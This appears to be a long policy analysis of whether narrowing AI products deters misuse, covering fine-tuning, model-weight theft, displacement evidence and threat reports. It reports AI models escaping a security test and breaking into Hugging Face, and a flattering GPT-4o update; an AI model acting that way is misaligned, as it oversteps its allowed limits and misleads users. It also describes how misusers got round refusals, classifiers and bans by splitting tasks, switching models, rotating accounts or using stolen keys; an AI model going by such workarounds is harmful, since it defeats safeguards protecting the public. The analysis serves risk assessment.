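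A stolen login gives the thief the owner's permissions. An ordinary customer's account still has the ordinary safeguards, but the account of a security company that Anthropic has vetted for Mythos gives access to a model that will write exploits. These few accounts therefore need much stronger protection than the rest. Even with one of them, the model's trained refusals remain, because removing them requires changing the weights, either through a fine-tuning service or on a stolen copy of the model.

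## Fine-tuning access and stolen weights

Both a fine-tuning customer and a thief can get a version of a model that refuses less. The customer's version stays on the provider's servers, where the provider can monitor it and switch it off, while the thief's copy runs on machines the thief chooses. Few people can steal a leading model's weights, and since May 2026 OpenAI has allowed far fewer people to fine-tune its models than before.

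### What a fine-tuning customer receives

To fine-tune a model, the customer supplies examples of the answers it wants, such as past conversations with its support staff. The provider trains a copy of the model on them and lets the customer send requests to that copy through the API, but never gives the customer the weights. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one customer asked whether a model they had paid to tune would stop working when OpenAI retired its base model, GPT-4.1 mini. It will stop working, because OpenAI shuts down tuned models on the same schedule as their base models.

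Fine-tuning can weaken a model's trained refusals. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that several research teams have shown this using providers' own fine-tuning services. A provider can screen the customer's data before training and test the fine-tuned model before releasing it. OpenAI appears to test the fine-tuned model, since a job can fail at a moderation step that evaluates refusals.

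The provider still hosts a fine-tuned copy, so safeguards outside the weights, such as classifiers and account checks, can stay in place. Suppose a model's trained refusals and an outside classifier each miss one harmful request in ten, and fail independently. One harmful request in a hundred gets through on the ordinary API. One in ten gets through on a tuned copy that refuses nothing, but the other nine set off the classifier under an account the provider can suspend. All of them get through on a stolen copy that has had its refusals removed and runs without a classifier.

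The tuned copy's safety then depends heavily on the classifier, and companies sometimes leave classifiers off by mistake. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blog's summary of the company's document, says that from May 2025 to April 2026 Anthropic had no blocking biology classifiers on traffic from the outside vendors whose workers rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they exchanged some 133 million messages and replies with the models. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later reviewed the transcripts it still had and found no evidence of concerning misuse. These workers were not fine-tuning customers, but the same mistake on a copy with weakened refusals would leave very little to prevent misuse.

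### OpenAI's closing service

OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning, the kind a customer can start without a special agreement. On May 7, 2026, it stopped taking fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one. On July 2, it also stopped taking new jobs from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. It will stop taking them from the remaining customers on January 6, 2027.

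The models they can tune are also old. The customer on OpenAI's forum wrote that only versions of GPT-4.1 were available for supervised fine-tuning, and only o4-mini for reinforcement fine-tuning. A forum answer from April, reposted as *Deprecation of fine tuned models, but still can't access newer ones?* (2026), noted that OpenAI's documentation did not list the GPT-5 family as open to fine-tuning. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on January 14, so a copy trained just before the deadline will be usable for little more than a week. Some customers may be able to keep a model running longer by arranging dedicated capacity.

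Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models and sets its own timetable. In February 2026 it extended fine-tuning of two even older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, for existing customers of its Foundry service (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*).

Someone Mylow turns away today therefore can't open an OpenAI account and start fine-tuning. They would have to work for an organisation that already does it, or get into its account, and they would get a modified GPT-4.1, which is far weaker than OpenAI's current models. If Mylow runs on GPT-5 or anything later, self-serve fine-tuning doesn't give access to the same weights, though private agreements with large customers might. OpenAI's timetable also doesn't apply to Google, Anthropic or Amazon. As of April 2026, AWS's documentation still covered tuned models on Bedrock.

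### What a thief gains and still needs

Topic filters, classifiers, account checks and monitoring all run on a company's servers, so a thief who copies a model's weights avoids the limits on every product that uses that model. Copying the weights behind Fable 5.2 would also give the thief Mythos 5.2 and the model inside Claude Security, without any vetting.

The developer also can't take back a stolen copy. Casper and colleagues give the example of an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI responded by restoring an earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open model downloaded more than three million times a month, because nobody can reliably stop people from using copies that already exist.

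Running a model is cheap compared with building it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates the computing cost of using a model at less than $0.005 per thousand tokens, so ten million tokens would cost under $50. That assumes suitable hardware, which for a large model can cost $200,000 or more to buy. A thief also needs the model's architecture, the design that determines how the weights fit together. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights, and thinks a thief might be able to infer it from the weights.

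Thieves then need skilled engineers to get the model running well on many processors. They also need secrecy, both while copying the weights and while using them. Leading models take up terabytes of storage, which makes copying them easier to notice. If the weights fill two terabytes and the developer caps outgoing traffic at ten megabytes a second, a thief who used the whole allowance would need more than two days to copy them. One who used a tenth of it to avoid attention would need over three weeks. Some experts RAND consulted thought such caps extremely useful, while others thought they would fail to stop theft and would badly disrupt legitimate work.

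### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and breaking into buildings. It sorted attackers into five categories of "operational capacity" (OC) and defined a security level (SL) for each. A later RAND report on protecting training techniques, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints the definitions.

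| Attacker category | Roughly comparable to | Budget for the operation | Examples | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited skills, for several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months; or an insider with fewer resources | Up to $1 million | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
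| OC4 | A hundred specialists with a state's resources, for a year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups | SL4 |
| OC5 | A thousand specialists years ahead of public knowledge, for several years | Up to $1 billion | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

The levels are imprecise. SL3 describes a system that can "likely" stop the third category, and SL5 one that could "plausibly" be claimed to stop most operations in the fifth. The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but not the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible.

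RAND notes that a state which already has the people, tools and undisclosed software flaws can carry out one more attack for much less than it cost to develop them, so the budgets also don't show what each attack would cost. In the cost formula, theft could be a fairly cheap route for such a state, while a criminal group would have to pay for much more from scratch.

The categories are harder to apply to insiders, because a disgruntled researcher may have no budget but already be able to reach the weights. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND's experts generally regarded as a significant risk. Some wanted developers to limit authorised access to a few dozen people, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

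### Whom Anthropic expects to stop

Developers do not normally announce a RAND level, so in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a security researcher estimated the companies' levels herself. She also said weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops, although she expected companies to move them into data centres.

In May 2025 Anthropic reported on its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which are partly meant to prevent the theft of model weights. Anthropic's policy aimed for strong protection against most attackers, including criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, its own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. This range of attackers is close to RAND's third category.

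The August 2026 risk report leaves out sophisticated insiders, as well as states that combine several previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop such attackers. According to rud.is, the report lists ten controls, including caps on outgoing traffic and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. The public version withholds caveats about six of the ten and doesn't identify which six.

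Critics have questioned whether Anthropic meets even the narrower target. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that "corporate espionage teams" must include any at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. All three sell Claude through their clouds, so Anthropic would have to protect the weights from the companies that own the machines the weights run on. A much less demanding reading would require protection only from cloud employees who can physically reach the machines but have no permission to access the weights. It would not cover a theft ordered by a cloud company's top executives. The policy's wording does not obviously settle which reading is correct.

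Anthropic recommends stronger protection for the industry as a whole. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that its 2026 policy names RAND's SL4 in those recommendations, and urges developers to guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive. Work on SL5, the top level, is at an early stage. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of a standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May 2026, and Nevo calls for a national effort to reach that level in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*.

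### Thefts so far

As of early December 2026, no confirmed theft of a closed frontier model's weights appears to be public. RAND counted at least one earlier case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, citing Meta's language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

Two break-ins in 2026 came close to weight theft but are worth distinguishing from it. The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview in April apparently relied on a key that contractors at Anthropic's data-labelling vendors had obtained. Anthropic said nobody had accessed the weights. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*. Hugging Face reported that internal datasets and user credentials were exposed, but ITPro mentions no stolen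 closed weights.

The lack of a confirmed case is evidence that criminals have not stolen model weights, since they would have reason to sell or publish them. It is much weaker evidence about states. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew of had never become public, and a state that stole a model would probably keep quiet to avoid losing its access to the developer's systems.

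### States that can steal and criminals who can't

| | Fine-tuned copy at OpenAI | Stolen copy |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the user | Fees for training and use | A serious intrusion or a well-placed insider, then hardware and engineers |
| Who can use it | Existing, active customers; no new jobs from January 6, 2027 | Capable states, some insiders, perhaps the best criminal groups |
| Which models | Mostly the GPT-4.1 generation | Whatever the thief reaches, possibly including unreleased models |
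| Safeguards left | Classifiers, monitoring, account checks and the power to withdraw the model | None that the thief can't remove |

Theft adds little to the case against narrowing Mylow, since a state that could steal OpenAI's weights could far more easily use ChatGPT. Theft matters more once hosted products become hard to misuse, because it limits how expensive a developer can make misuse for someone able to steal the model. If a state can get the weights for $2 million, no classifier can raise the state's cost of misuse above that, though the same classifier may stop a criminal who can't steal them.

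In the worked example, a thousand people would cause expected harm of 1,099,000. Suppose a state would cause another 1,000,000, and the developer closes every hosted route. The thousand people give up, because none of them values the result at more than $20,000, but the state steals the weights. The developer has removed 52% of the total harm, including all of the harm from the people who can't steal the weights. If the state would cause 20,000,000 instead, the same safeguards remove only 5% of the total, but they still stop all thousand people.

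If a few states could steal a model, that is a good reason to doubt that its safeguards contain *all* misuse, but little reason to doubt that they stop ordinary criminals, unless the stolen copy spreads. A thief might publish the weights or sell access through a reseller. If access then cost $60, the opportunists and highly determined actors in the example would return, with expected harm of 1,090,000. A 5% chance of that in a given year adds 54,500 to that year's expected harm. A state has some reason to avoid this, since selling access would risk exposing the theft, but a criminal or an angry employee may not care about that risk.

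Closing the hosted routes also makes stealing the weights more attractive. In its August report, Anthropic makes this point about its own defences, including stricter checks on customers, each of which makes it harder to use a hosted model without safeguards. A developer that tightens its API without improving the security of its weights may therefore push its most capable adversaries towards the one route it can't monitor.

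More attackers may also become able to steal weights. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) concludes that AI has removed much of the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored operations and individuals. Nevo also expects AI to strengthen attackers with fewer resources. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models found and used a previously unknown software flaw on their own, a capability that used to distinguish well-funded teams. RAND defines its categories of attacker by people, months and dollars, but ten criminals with such a model might be able to do what used to take a hundred specialists. Defenders can use the same models, but Anthropic expects attackers to gain faster.

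## Whether blocked users go elsewhere

People turned away by a restricted AI product can reach a model in other ways, some of which cost very little. No one appears to have published a count of how many do so for any such product. The nearest evidence comes from crime prevention, age checks on pornography sites, and the limits that the social network X put on its chatbot Grok in January 2026.

### Four responses to a restriction

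Suppose Lowe's restricts Mylow so that a hundred people a week can no longer use it to write malware. Some take the request to ChatGPT (displacement), and others drop the idea (deterrence). A few may give up for now but find another route next month, so the restriction only delays them. Misuse of ChatGPT might even fall, for instance if people hear about Mylow's new limits and assume that OpenAI has tightened restrictions everywhere. Criminologists call it a diffusion of benefits when a restriction reduces harm beyond its target.

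| Response | Misuse of the restricted product | Misuse of other routes | Total misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Falls | Rises | Falls by less than the product's own figures suggest, or not at all |
| Deterrence | Falls | Stays the same | Falls and stays down |
| Delay | Falls | Stays the same at first, then rises | Falls, then recovers |
| Diffusion of benefits | Falls | Falls | Falls by more than the product's own figures suggest |

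A simple measure is the displaced share, which is the rise in misuse on other routes divided by the fall on the restricted one. If misuse of Mylow falls by 100 requests a week and misuse elsewhere rises by 80, the displaced share is 80%. A share of 100% would mean complete displacement, and a negative share would mean diffusion, where misuse elsewhere falls too. Both changes have to be measured against what would have happened without the restriction, and estimating that is usually the hard part.

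Real data mix these responses. If 30 of the hundred people switch to ChatGPT while 30 of its existing misusers get scared and stop, ChatGPT's total number of misusers stays the same, and it looks as though nobody switched. Lowe's could not see even that total, because it sees only Mylow's traffic.

### Crime prevention

Situational crime prevention makes crimes harder or riskier to commit, through measures such as better locks and lighting. For decades, people have objected that it simply displaces crime, for example by sending burglars to the next street. In 2009 the criminologists Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of such projects, which contained 574 checks for displacement or for diffusion, in which the reduction in crime spreads beyond the project's targets. They found displacement in 26% of the checks and diffusion in 27%.

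The 26% is the proportion of checks that found signs of displacement, not the proportion of crime that moved, so a project that displaced three burglaries counts the same as one that displaced three hundred. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains that two reviewers recorded whether the evidence in each case was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and recommends using the figures only as a general guide.

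The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that when crime was displaced, the amount displaced tended to be smaller than the reduction at the target. This suggests complete displacement was uncommon, although only 13 of the studies had enough data to work out a project's overall effect.

Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) later reviewed police operations that concentrate on particular places, in *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*. They found that crime also fell in the surrounding areas in most of the projects where they could make this comparison. They concluded that displacement was "far from inevitable" and diffusion of benefits to nearby areas more likely, but they could not test this comparison statistically. 3ie, which appraises research on public programmes, rates its confidence in the review as "Low".

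These reviews are good evidence that displacement does not always happen, but much weaker evidence about Mylow. A burglar who avoids one street has to travel to another, work out which houses are empty and plan a new way home, and some burglars break in only because they happen to pass an open window. Someone Mylow refuses only has to paste the same sentence into ChatGPT. Studies of nearby streets can also miss crime that moves further away or takes another form, and a website has no equivalent of nearby streets where researchers could look for displacement.

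### Age checks on pornography sites

Age-verification laws are a closer comparison, because the people they affect can switch in seconds. Since January 2023, 25 US states have required pornography sites to verify that visitors are adults, for example with a government ID. Pornhub, the largest of these sites, blocked visitors from nearly all of those states. XVideos, a large competitor run from the Czech Republic, ignored the laws and stayed open. People could still reach Pornhub with a VPN, which makes a device appear to be somewhere else.

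Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, studied age-verification laws using Google Trends, which rates a search term's popularity from 0 to 100. They used a synthetic control design, which uses search patterns in states that had not adopted a law to estimate what searches in a state with one would have looked like without it. They registered their hypotheses in advance, then repeated the analysis in many ways to check whether the results held.

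| Search term | Change in the three months after a law took effect |
|---|---|
| Pornhub | −51% |
| XVideos | +48.1% |
| VPN | +23.6% |
| Porn | +4.3% |

Searches for Pornhub fell by 51% and searches for XVideos rose by 48.1%, but Pornhub started with about three times as many searches. Out of every 400 initial searches for the two sites, about 300 were for Pornhub and 100 for XVideos. The fall therefore removed about 153 searches, and the rise added about 48. The displaced share is about 31%, which fits the estimate by Lang and colleagues that the net reduction was roughly two-thirds of the visible fall.

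The true figure is probably higher. The two sites make up only about 40% of the market, and Google Trends can't correctly locate a search made through a VPN. Brown, Davis and Pope (2026) avoided this in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* by using browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 US internet users whose home area they knew. They compared devices in states where Pornhub had closed with devices in states where it had not, or had not yet.

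They then looked at the 25 most-used pornography sites. Of the time people had spent on the sites that later restricted access, 59% stayed on those sites, apparently mostly through VPNs. Another 21% moved to sites that ignored the laws, and the remaining 21% stopped (the figures are rounded). About 80% of the restricted use therefore continued, and search data alone would have missed much of it.

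For a narrowed product like Mylow, using a VPN is like tricking the topic filter, and moving to XVideos is like going to ChatGPT. In the cost formula, the block raised *c* only slightly, and *m* was already low. Even a better block might not have stopped the VPN users. Brown and colleagues note that checking age on the device could make VPNs less useful, but people could still switch to a site that ignores the law.

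Almost everyone who switched went to XVideos or XNXX, the two largest sites that stayed open, and the researchers found no meaningful movement to obscure sites. People seem to go to an alternative they have already heard of. The pattern held through the eight weeks after each closure, so there was little sign that people had just delayed looking for a workaround.

Total time on the 25 sites fell by only about 10%, because half of that time had been spent on sites that never restricted access. A company could report the same result as a 21% reduction if it counted only the restricted sites, or as a 10% reduction if it counted all 25.

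Most people in the panel used desktop computers, and the panel missed anything they viewed in private browsing windows. It included only adults, so it provides little evidence about teenagers, whom the laws were meant to protect. Young adults stopped less often than people aged 25 to 44, but desktop users in households with children stopped more often than those in households without children.

### Deepfake forums

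Visitors to Pornhub had little reason to fear punishment for using a VPN. People who post deepfake pornography (fake sexual images of real people made without their consent) are more like the misusers a safety team worries about. On April 28, 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which made publishing such images a federal crime. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known sites for them, shut down after losing a service provider.

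Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, tracked three other sites, comparing the sections that carry deepfake pornography with other sections of the same site. One forum averaged 737 more posts a week than expected. A 4chan board, where most threads in a sample asked for such images, averaged 3,294 more. The third site had 103 more posts a week tagged as AI-generated, but the number tagged as fakes or celebrities did not change significantly. The researchers concluded that the activity had moved between sites rather than shrunk.

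The increases seem too large to be displacement alone. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro use an earlier count by Han and colleagues of 48,734 posts on MrDeepfakes, which is roughly 130 a week over the site's lifetime of about seven years. Even if the site was busier towards the end, its former users could hardly account for 737 extra posts a week on one forum. Growing interest in AI images, or publicity about the law, may be behind much of the rise. Posting on that forum had also started to climb in March, before the vote, and 4chan was offline for much of late April.

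Given these results, the law and the closure probably deterred few people on these three sites, at least at first. The results don't show what share of MrDeepfakes' users moved. There is a precedent for moving, though, since MrDeepfakes opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfakes forum.

### Grok on X and Grok elsewhere

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok's public account to undress people in photographs. Grok was also available through image tools inside X and through a separate app and website, all run by xAI. X twice restricted the use of Grok on its own platform.

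| Date | What X restricted | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|
| January 8 or 9, 2026 | Free users could no longer get images by publicly replying to Grok's account | Paid access; editing on X's desktop site and from a menu in the X app; the separate Grok app and website |
| January 14, 2026 | Grok's account would no longer put real people in revealing clothing for anyone; in places where such images are illegal, X also said it would block them in Grok's tools inside X | The separate Grok app and website |

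TechSpot reported that, after the first restriction, people using the X app could still edit a picture by pressing and holding it.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted the images that Grok's account posted before and after December 31, when Elon Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. The account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that date and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about fourteen times as many. The reporters estimated that at least 1.8 million of the later images were sexualised images of women. They write that the January 8 limit significantly reduced the number of images, but they give no count for the days that followed.

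AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found that 53% of a sample of more than 20,000 images from around the end of December showed people in minimal clothing. By January 13–14 the share was below 10%, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). Even if Grok had kept posting as many images as before, the number showing people in minimal clothing would have fallen by more than 80%. Much of the drop seems to have come before the second restriction could have had an effect, so that part may reflect the first restriction or changes that X had not announced.

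Grok's website and app stayed far more permissive, and AI Forensics found that they could still produce full nudity and sexual acts. Euronews (2026) reported that, in an analysis from mid-January, the overwhelming majority of the content users had generated with Grok showed nudity or sexual activity. Months later, *Wired* checked hundreds of public links on Grok's website and found that dozens led to sexualised images or videos, according to Social Media Today.

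Nobody has published how many such images the app and website produced before January 8, so this evidence can't show whether their users came from X or were already there.

It is also unclear why misuse on X fell. *New York Times* reporters date the first restriction to January 8. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, had contacted X on January 5 and set a deadline of January 9. It then opened a formal investigation, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. Someone who stopped on January 10 might have hit the paywall, heard that regulators were involved, or lost interest in a trend that was ten days old. Press coverage could also have sent more blocked users elsewhere, since several articles told readers that the app still worked.

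Even if every user had moved to the app, the restriction on X might still have prevented some of the harm. On X, Grok posted the altered picture in public, often in reply to the person it showed. The app makes the image in private, so someone who wants to humiliate a stranger has to post it themselves. Experts on online harassment told Conger and colleagues that the public nature and scale of the images on X were unique. But for people who wanted explicit pictures for themselves, the app was better than Grok on X had been.

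### How complete displacement is likely to be

I expect displacement from a narrowed chat assistant to be closer to the 80% in the browsing data than to anything in the crime reviews, and probably higher than 80%. Someone who wants malware from Mylow can turn to ChatGPT, which is free and familiar. The people who left Pornhub had an equally familiar alternative, yet about a fifth of their time on restricted sites did not reappear on any pornography site in the data, which suggests that even a small inconvenience puts some people off.

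Fewer blocked users will probably go elsewhere when the restricted product offers something the alternatives lack, as X's public replies did, or when the alternatives are obscure or expensive. The number also depends on how many routes close at once. X left the Grok app open, so blocked users only had to download it. If xAI had applied the same limits everywhere, they would have had to find another company's image generator, and some would not have bothered. But people who care enough can get around quite elaborate barriers, as users in China do by buying access to Claude through resellers.

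The displaced share is measured in hours, posts or people, not in harm. In the worked example with the API at $50, only 10% of people moved, but they accounted for more than 99% of the expected harm.

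## Which misusers narrowing deters

The value of a product's limits depends on which misusers give up when they reach them. The companies that run the models have the best evidence about who misuses them and what these people do after a refusal.

### What the threat reports cover

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish reports on people they have caught misusing their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and novel, and warns that they are not typical.

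These reports cover only the misuse a company detects. Someone who asks Mylow for malware, gets a refusal and gives up leaves almost nothing for an investigator to find, while someone who keeps trying for weeks leaves a long record. The reports can therefore show that some people persist, but not how many give up. They also miss most of what people do with models they run on their own computers.

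In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to classify the user's techniques, so the sample probably over-represents heavy users. About 80% had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can run commands as well as write code.

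Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100 that added up the threat the person posed, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact. People who used only the chat product, only the API or only coding tools had about the same scores. Choice of interface is therefore a weak indicator of how dangerous someone is, at least when every interface gives broad access to a general model. The result doesn't show that a scanner that doesn't accept prompts would be just as risky.

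Most cases in these reports involve general products such as Claude Code, ChatGPT and the Gemini API. This may be because misusers rarely bother with narrowed products, or because developers find it hard to identify the users behind a shop's traffic.

The February edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes one exception, a phishing kit that imitated a cryptocurrency exchange. Google concluded from traces in the code that someone had built the kit with Lovable, an AI service for making websites and apps. A fake login page is a website, so restricting Lovable to making websites and apps would not have prevented this.

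### After a refusal or a ban

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT, so the refusal can't have delayed it by much more than two weeks.

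The other cases in this table come from Anthropic.

| Who | Obstacle | What they did next |
|---|---|---|
| User linked to Chinese law enforcement | ChatGPT refused to plan the campaign | Apparently ran it without ChatGPT |
| Developers of an AI platform for virologists | Claude refused sensitive requests, and Anthropic banned their accounts | Sent such requests to a competitor's model, and regained access to Claude within days |
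| Avian influenza researcher | Classifiers blocked the work on Anthropic's stronger models | Used two of its weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 |
| Zhipu, a Chinese AI company trying to copy Fable's cyber abilities | Fable's safeguards spoiled the results | Switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model |
| Iranian malware developer | Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests | Split the work into smaller tasks across later sessions |
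| Alibaba, copying Claude's reasoning to train its own models | Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts | Quickly moved to a second pool |
| Russian-speaking extortionist | Anthropic had not released the model they wanted | Tried more than a dozen ways to reach it, and failed each time |

None of them gave up at the first obstacle, but several ended up with less than they wanted. Anthropic judged that Claude gave the influenza researcher mainly clerical help, because the researcher couldn't access the stronger models.

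Misusers commonly use several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) noted that more of the people OpenAI caught seemed to be combining them. Some do so because one model refuses a request, and others because different models suit different tasks. A Russian-linked propagandist who wrote articles with ChatGPT also asked it for prompts to use with Google's Gemini.

Strong safeguards seem to affect which models people misuse. In the period its report covers, Anthropic found malicious cyber operations on its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models but none on Fable or Mythos. That is encouraging, but Fable came out in June and was offline for nineteen days, so misusers had less than three months to try it.

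### Seven kinds of misuser

The verdicts below are for a shopping assistant such as Mylow, with ChatGPT and the general API still available. "Moved" means the person gets similar help another way, and "unaffected" means they would not have used the shopping assistant anyway.

| Misuser | Motive | Budget | Other routes they know | Exposure to detection | Verdict | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
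| Curious user | Amusement | None | Free chat products | Some, but little to fear | Mostly stopped | Inference |
| Person acting on impulse | Anger, desire or a grudge | Almost none | Free chat products and apps | High, if they use their own account | Some stopped, most moved | Evidence from other fields |
| Employee with one approved tool | Convenience, money or a grudge | The employer pays | Public chat products on a phone | High, if the employer keeps logs | Stopped if the task needs company data, otherwise moved | Inference |
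| Low-skill criminal | Money or a cause | Tens or hundreds of dollars | General products and underground services | Moderate | Mostly unaffected, some moved | Evidence |
| Organised criminals | Money | Thousands of dollars or more | Every hosted route, including stolen keys | Lower, because accounts are replaceable | Unaffected | Evidence |
| Lone actor seeking mass harm | Ideology or revenge | Usually modest | General products and open models | High, with no colleagues to take over | Moved, perhaps briefly delayed | Inference |
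| State group | Orders | Very large | Every route, including models it runs itself | Variable, but members rarely face arrest | Unaffected | Evidence |

Some users ask Mylow for malware only to see whether a hardware store's assistant will write it. ChatGPT is no substitute because they enjoy getting a product to do something it wasn't meant for. A topic limit stops most of these people, but they would have done little harm.

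People acting on impulse are different because they want the result. Someone furious with a former partner might ask whatever assistant is open to write a threatening message. If Mylow refuses, they can open ChatGPT in a few seconds, and the studies of pornography sites suggest that most people would make a switch that easy. A few may calm down first, so even a short delay could prevent some harm.

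Whether narrowing deters an employee depends on what they need. Suppose a chain's internal assistant can search customer records, and a worker wants the address of someone they have been harassing. ChatGPT can't help, because it has no access to those records. If the worker has no other way to see them, *m*, the cost of the cheapest other route in the cost formula, is effectively infinite. Removing the search tool, or limiting it to a customer's current order, would stop that worker. A topic filter on the same assistant would not stop someone who wanted help with malware, because they could use the same model on their phone.

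Low-skill criminals mostly start with general products, but they can also pay someone else to get around restrictions for them. Google investigated Xanthorox, an underground service advertised as a custom, privately hosted AI for writing malware and phishing messages, and found that it ran on several commercial products, including Gemini. Its customers did not need to know how to get past Gemini's safeguards, or even that they were using Gemini.

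Scam networks in Cambodia also used general products. In one of OpenAI's cases, workers used ChatGPT accounts to write and translate messages, while an automated chatbot posed as a flirtatious receptionist for a fake dating agency. A few workers made little effort to hide, giving their occupation as "scammer" when they asked for tax advice. The network appeared to be defrauding hundreds of people a month, though OpenAI could not verify the network's figures.

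Other organised criminals steal the access they need. Extortionists linked to the ShinyHunters group took AI keys during break-ins and used one for about three weeks to attack further victims. Anthropic reports that criminals also search apps, websites and chatbots for exposed keys. The key that Lowe's uses to reach OpenAI's models would be the most valuable part of Mylow to such a group. Limiting Mylow's topics would not protect that key if Lowe's left it where the public could read it.

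A criminal can also own the narrowed product. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played most of the people a user might match with. In two weeks, Anthropic found over 4,700 of these personas and at least 25,000 people talking to them. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed the deception.

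There is much less evidence about lone actors who want to kill many people. Anthropic's September report describes five biology cases, but the users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. Their behaviour shows which routes a lone attacker could use, but a lone attacker has no institution to offer an innocent explanation and no colleague to take over after an arrest. Fear of detection may therefore deter them more than the effort of finding another model.

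State groups have the most options, and some can run models themselves or steal the weights. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement described 300 people working on influence campaigns in one province, with the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 running locally. States still use hosted models too. Google reports that a China-based hacking group used Gemini several days a week, even though Gemini refused to create the malicious tools the group asked for. Limits on a shopping assistant would not deter such a group.

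The verdicts would change for Claude Security, because low-skill criminals can't easily get an exploit from Mythos elsewhere. Many would probably fail or settle for a weaker model, as the extortionist and the influenza researcher did.

### Whether determined actors cause most of the harm

If Mylow is restricted, misusers can still turn to ChatGPT, so almost anyone with a purpose counts as a determined actor, even a scammer who hopes to make $200. That makes it easy to accept the premise that determined actors cause most of the harm. The alternative to Claude Security costs far more, so there the premise holds only if most of the harm comes from the few people who could still get an equally good exploit.

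Who is deterred also depends on the kind of harm. Most people who used Grok to make sexualised images on X presumably hadn't planned it and wouldn't have paid to do it, so casual users may have caused much of that harm.

Determined misusers also don't always succeed. A police force backed the Chinese campaign against Takaichi, but the most popular of its memes that OpenAI found on the art site Pixiv had 108 views, and its YouTube videos had fewer than ten views each.

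One person can now do damage through computer intrusions on a scale that used to require a team. Anthropic describes a French-speaking activist who used stolen keys for a month to attack European political parties, media and think tanks. The activist got inside at least 14 of 42 targets and took about 140,000 records from a campaign platform, including people's political opinions. A Russian espionage group in the same report targeted more than 20 organisations. These numbers suggest that the estimate can't leave out small operators, though they don't measure harm, since one defence ministry's mailboxes may matter more than a dozen party websites.

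Guru and colleagues found that a person's technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of their risk score (0.28, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The share of accounts scoring medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of their study to 56% in the second. They say better detection may explain some of the increase, but they also saw more people with low or moderate skills using Claude inside networks they had already broken into.

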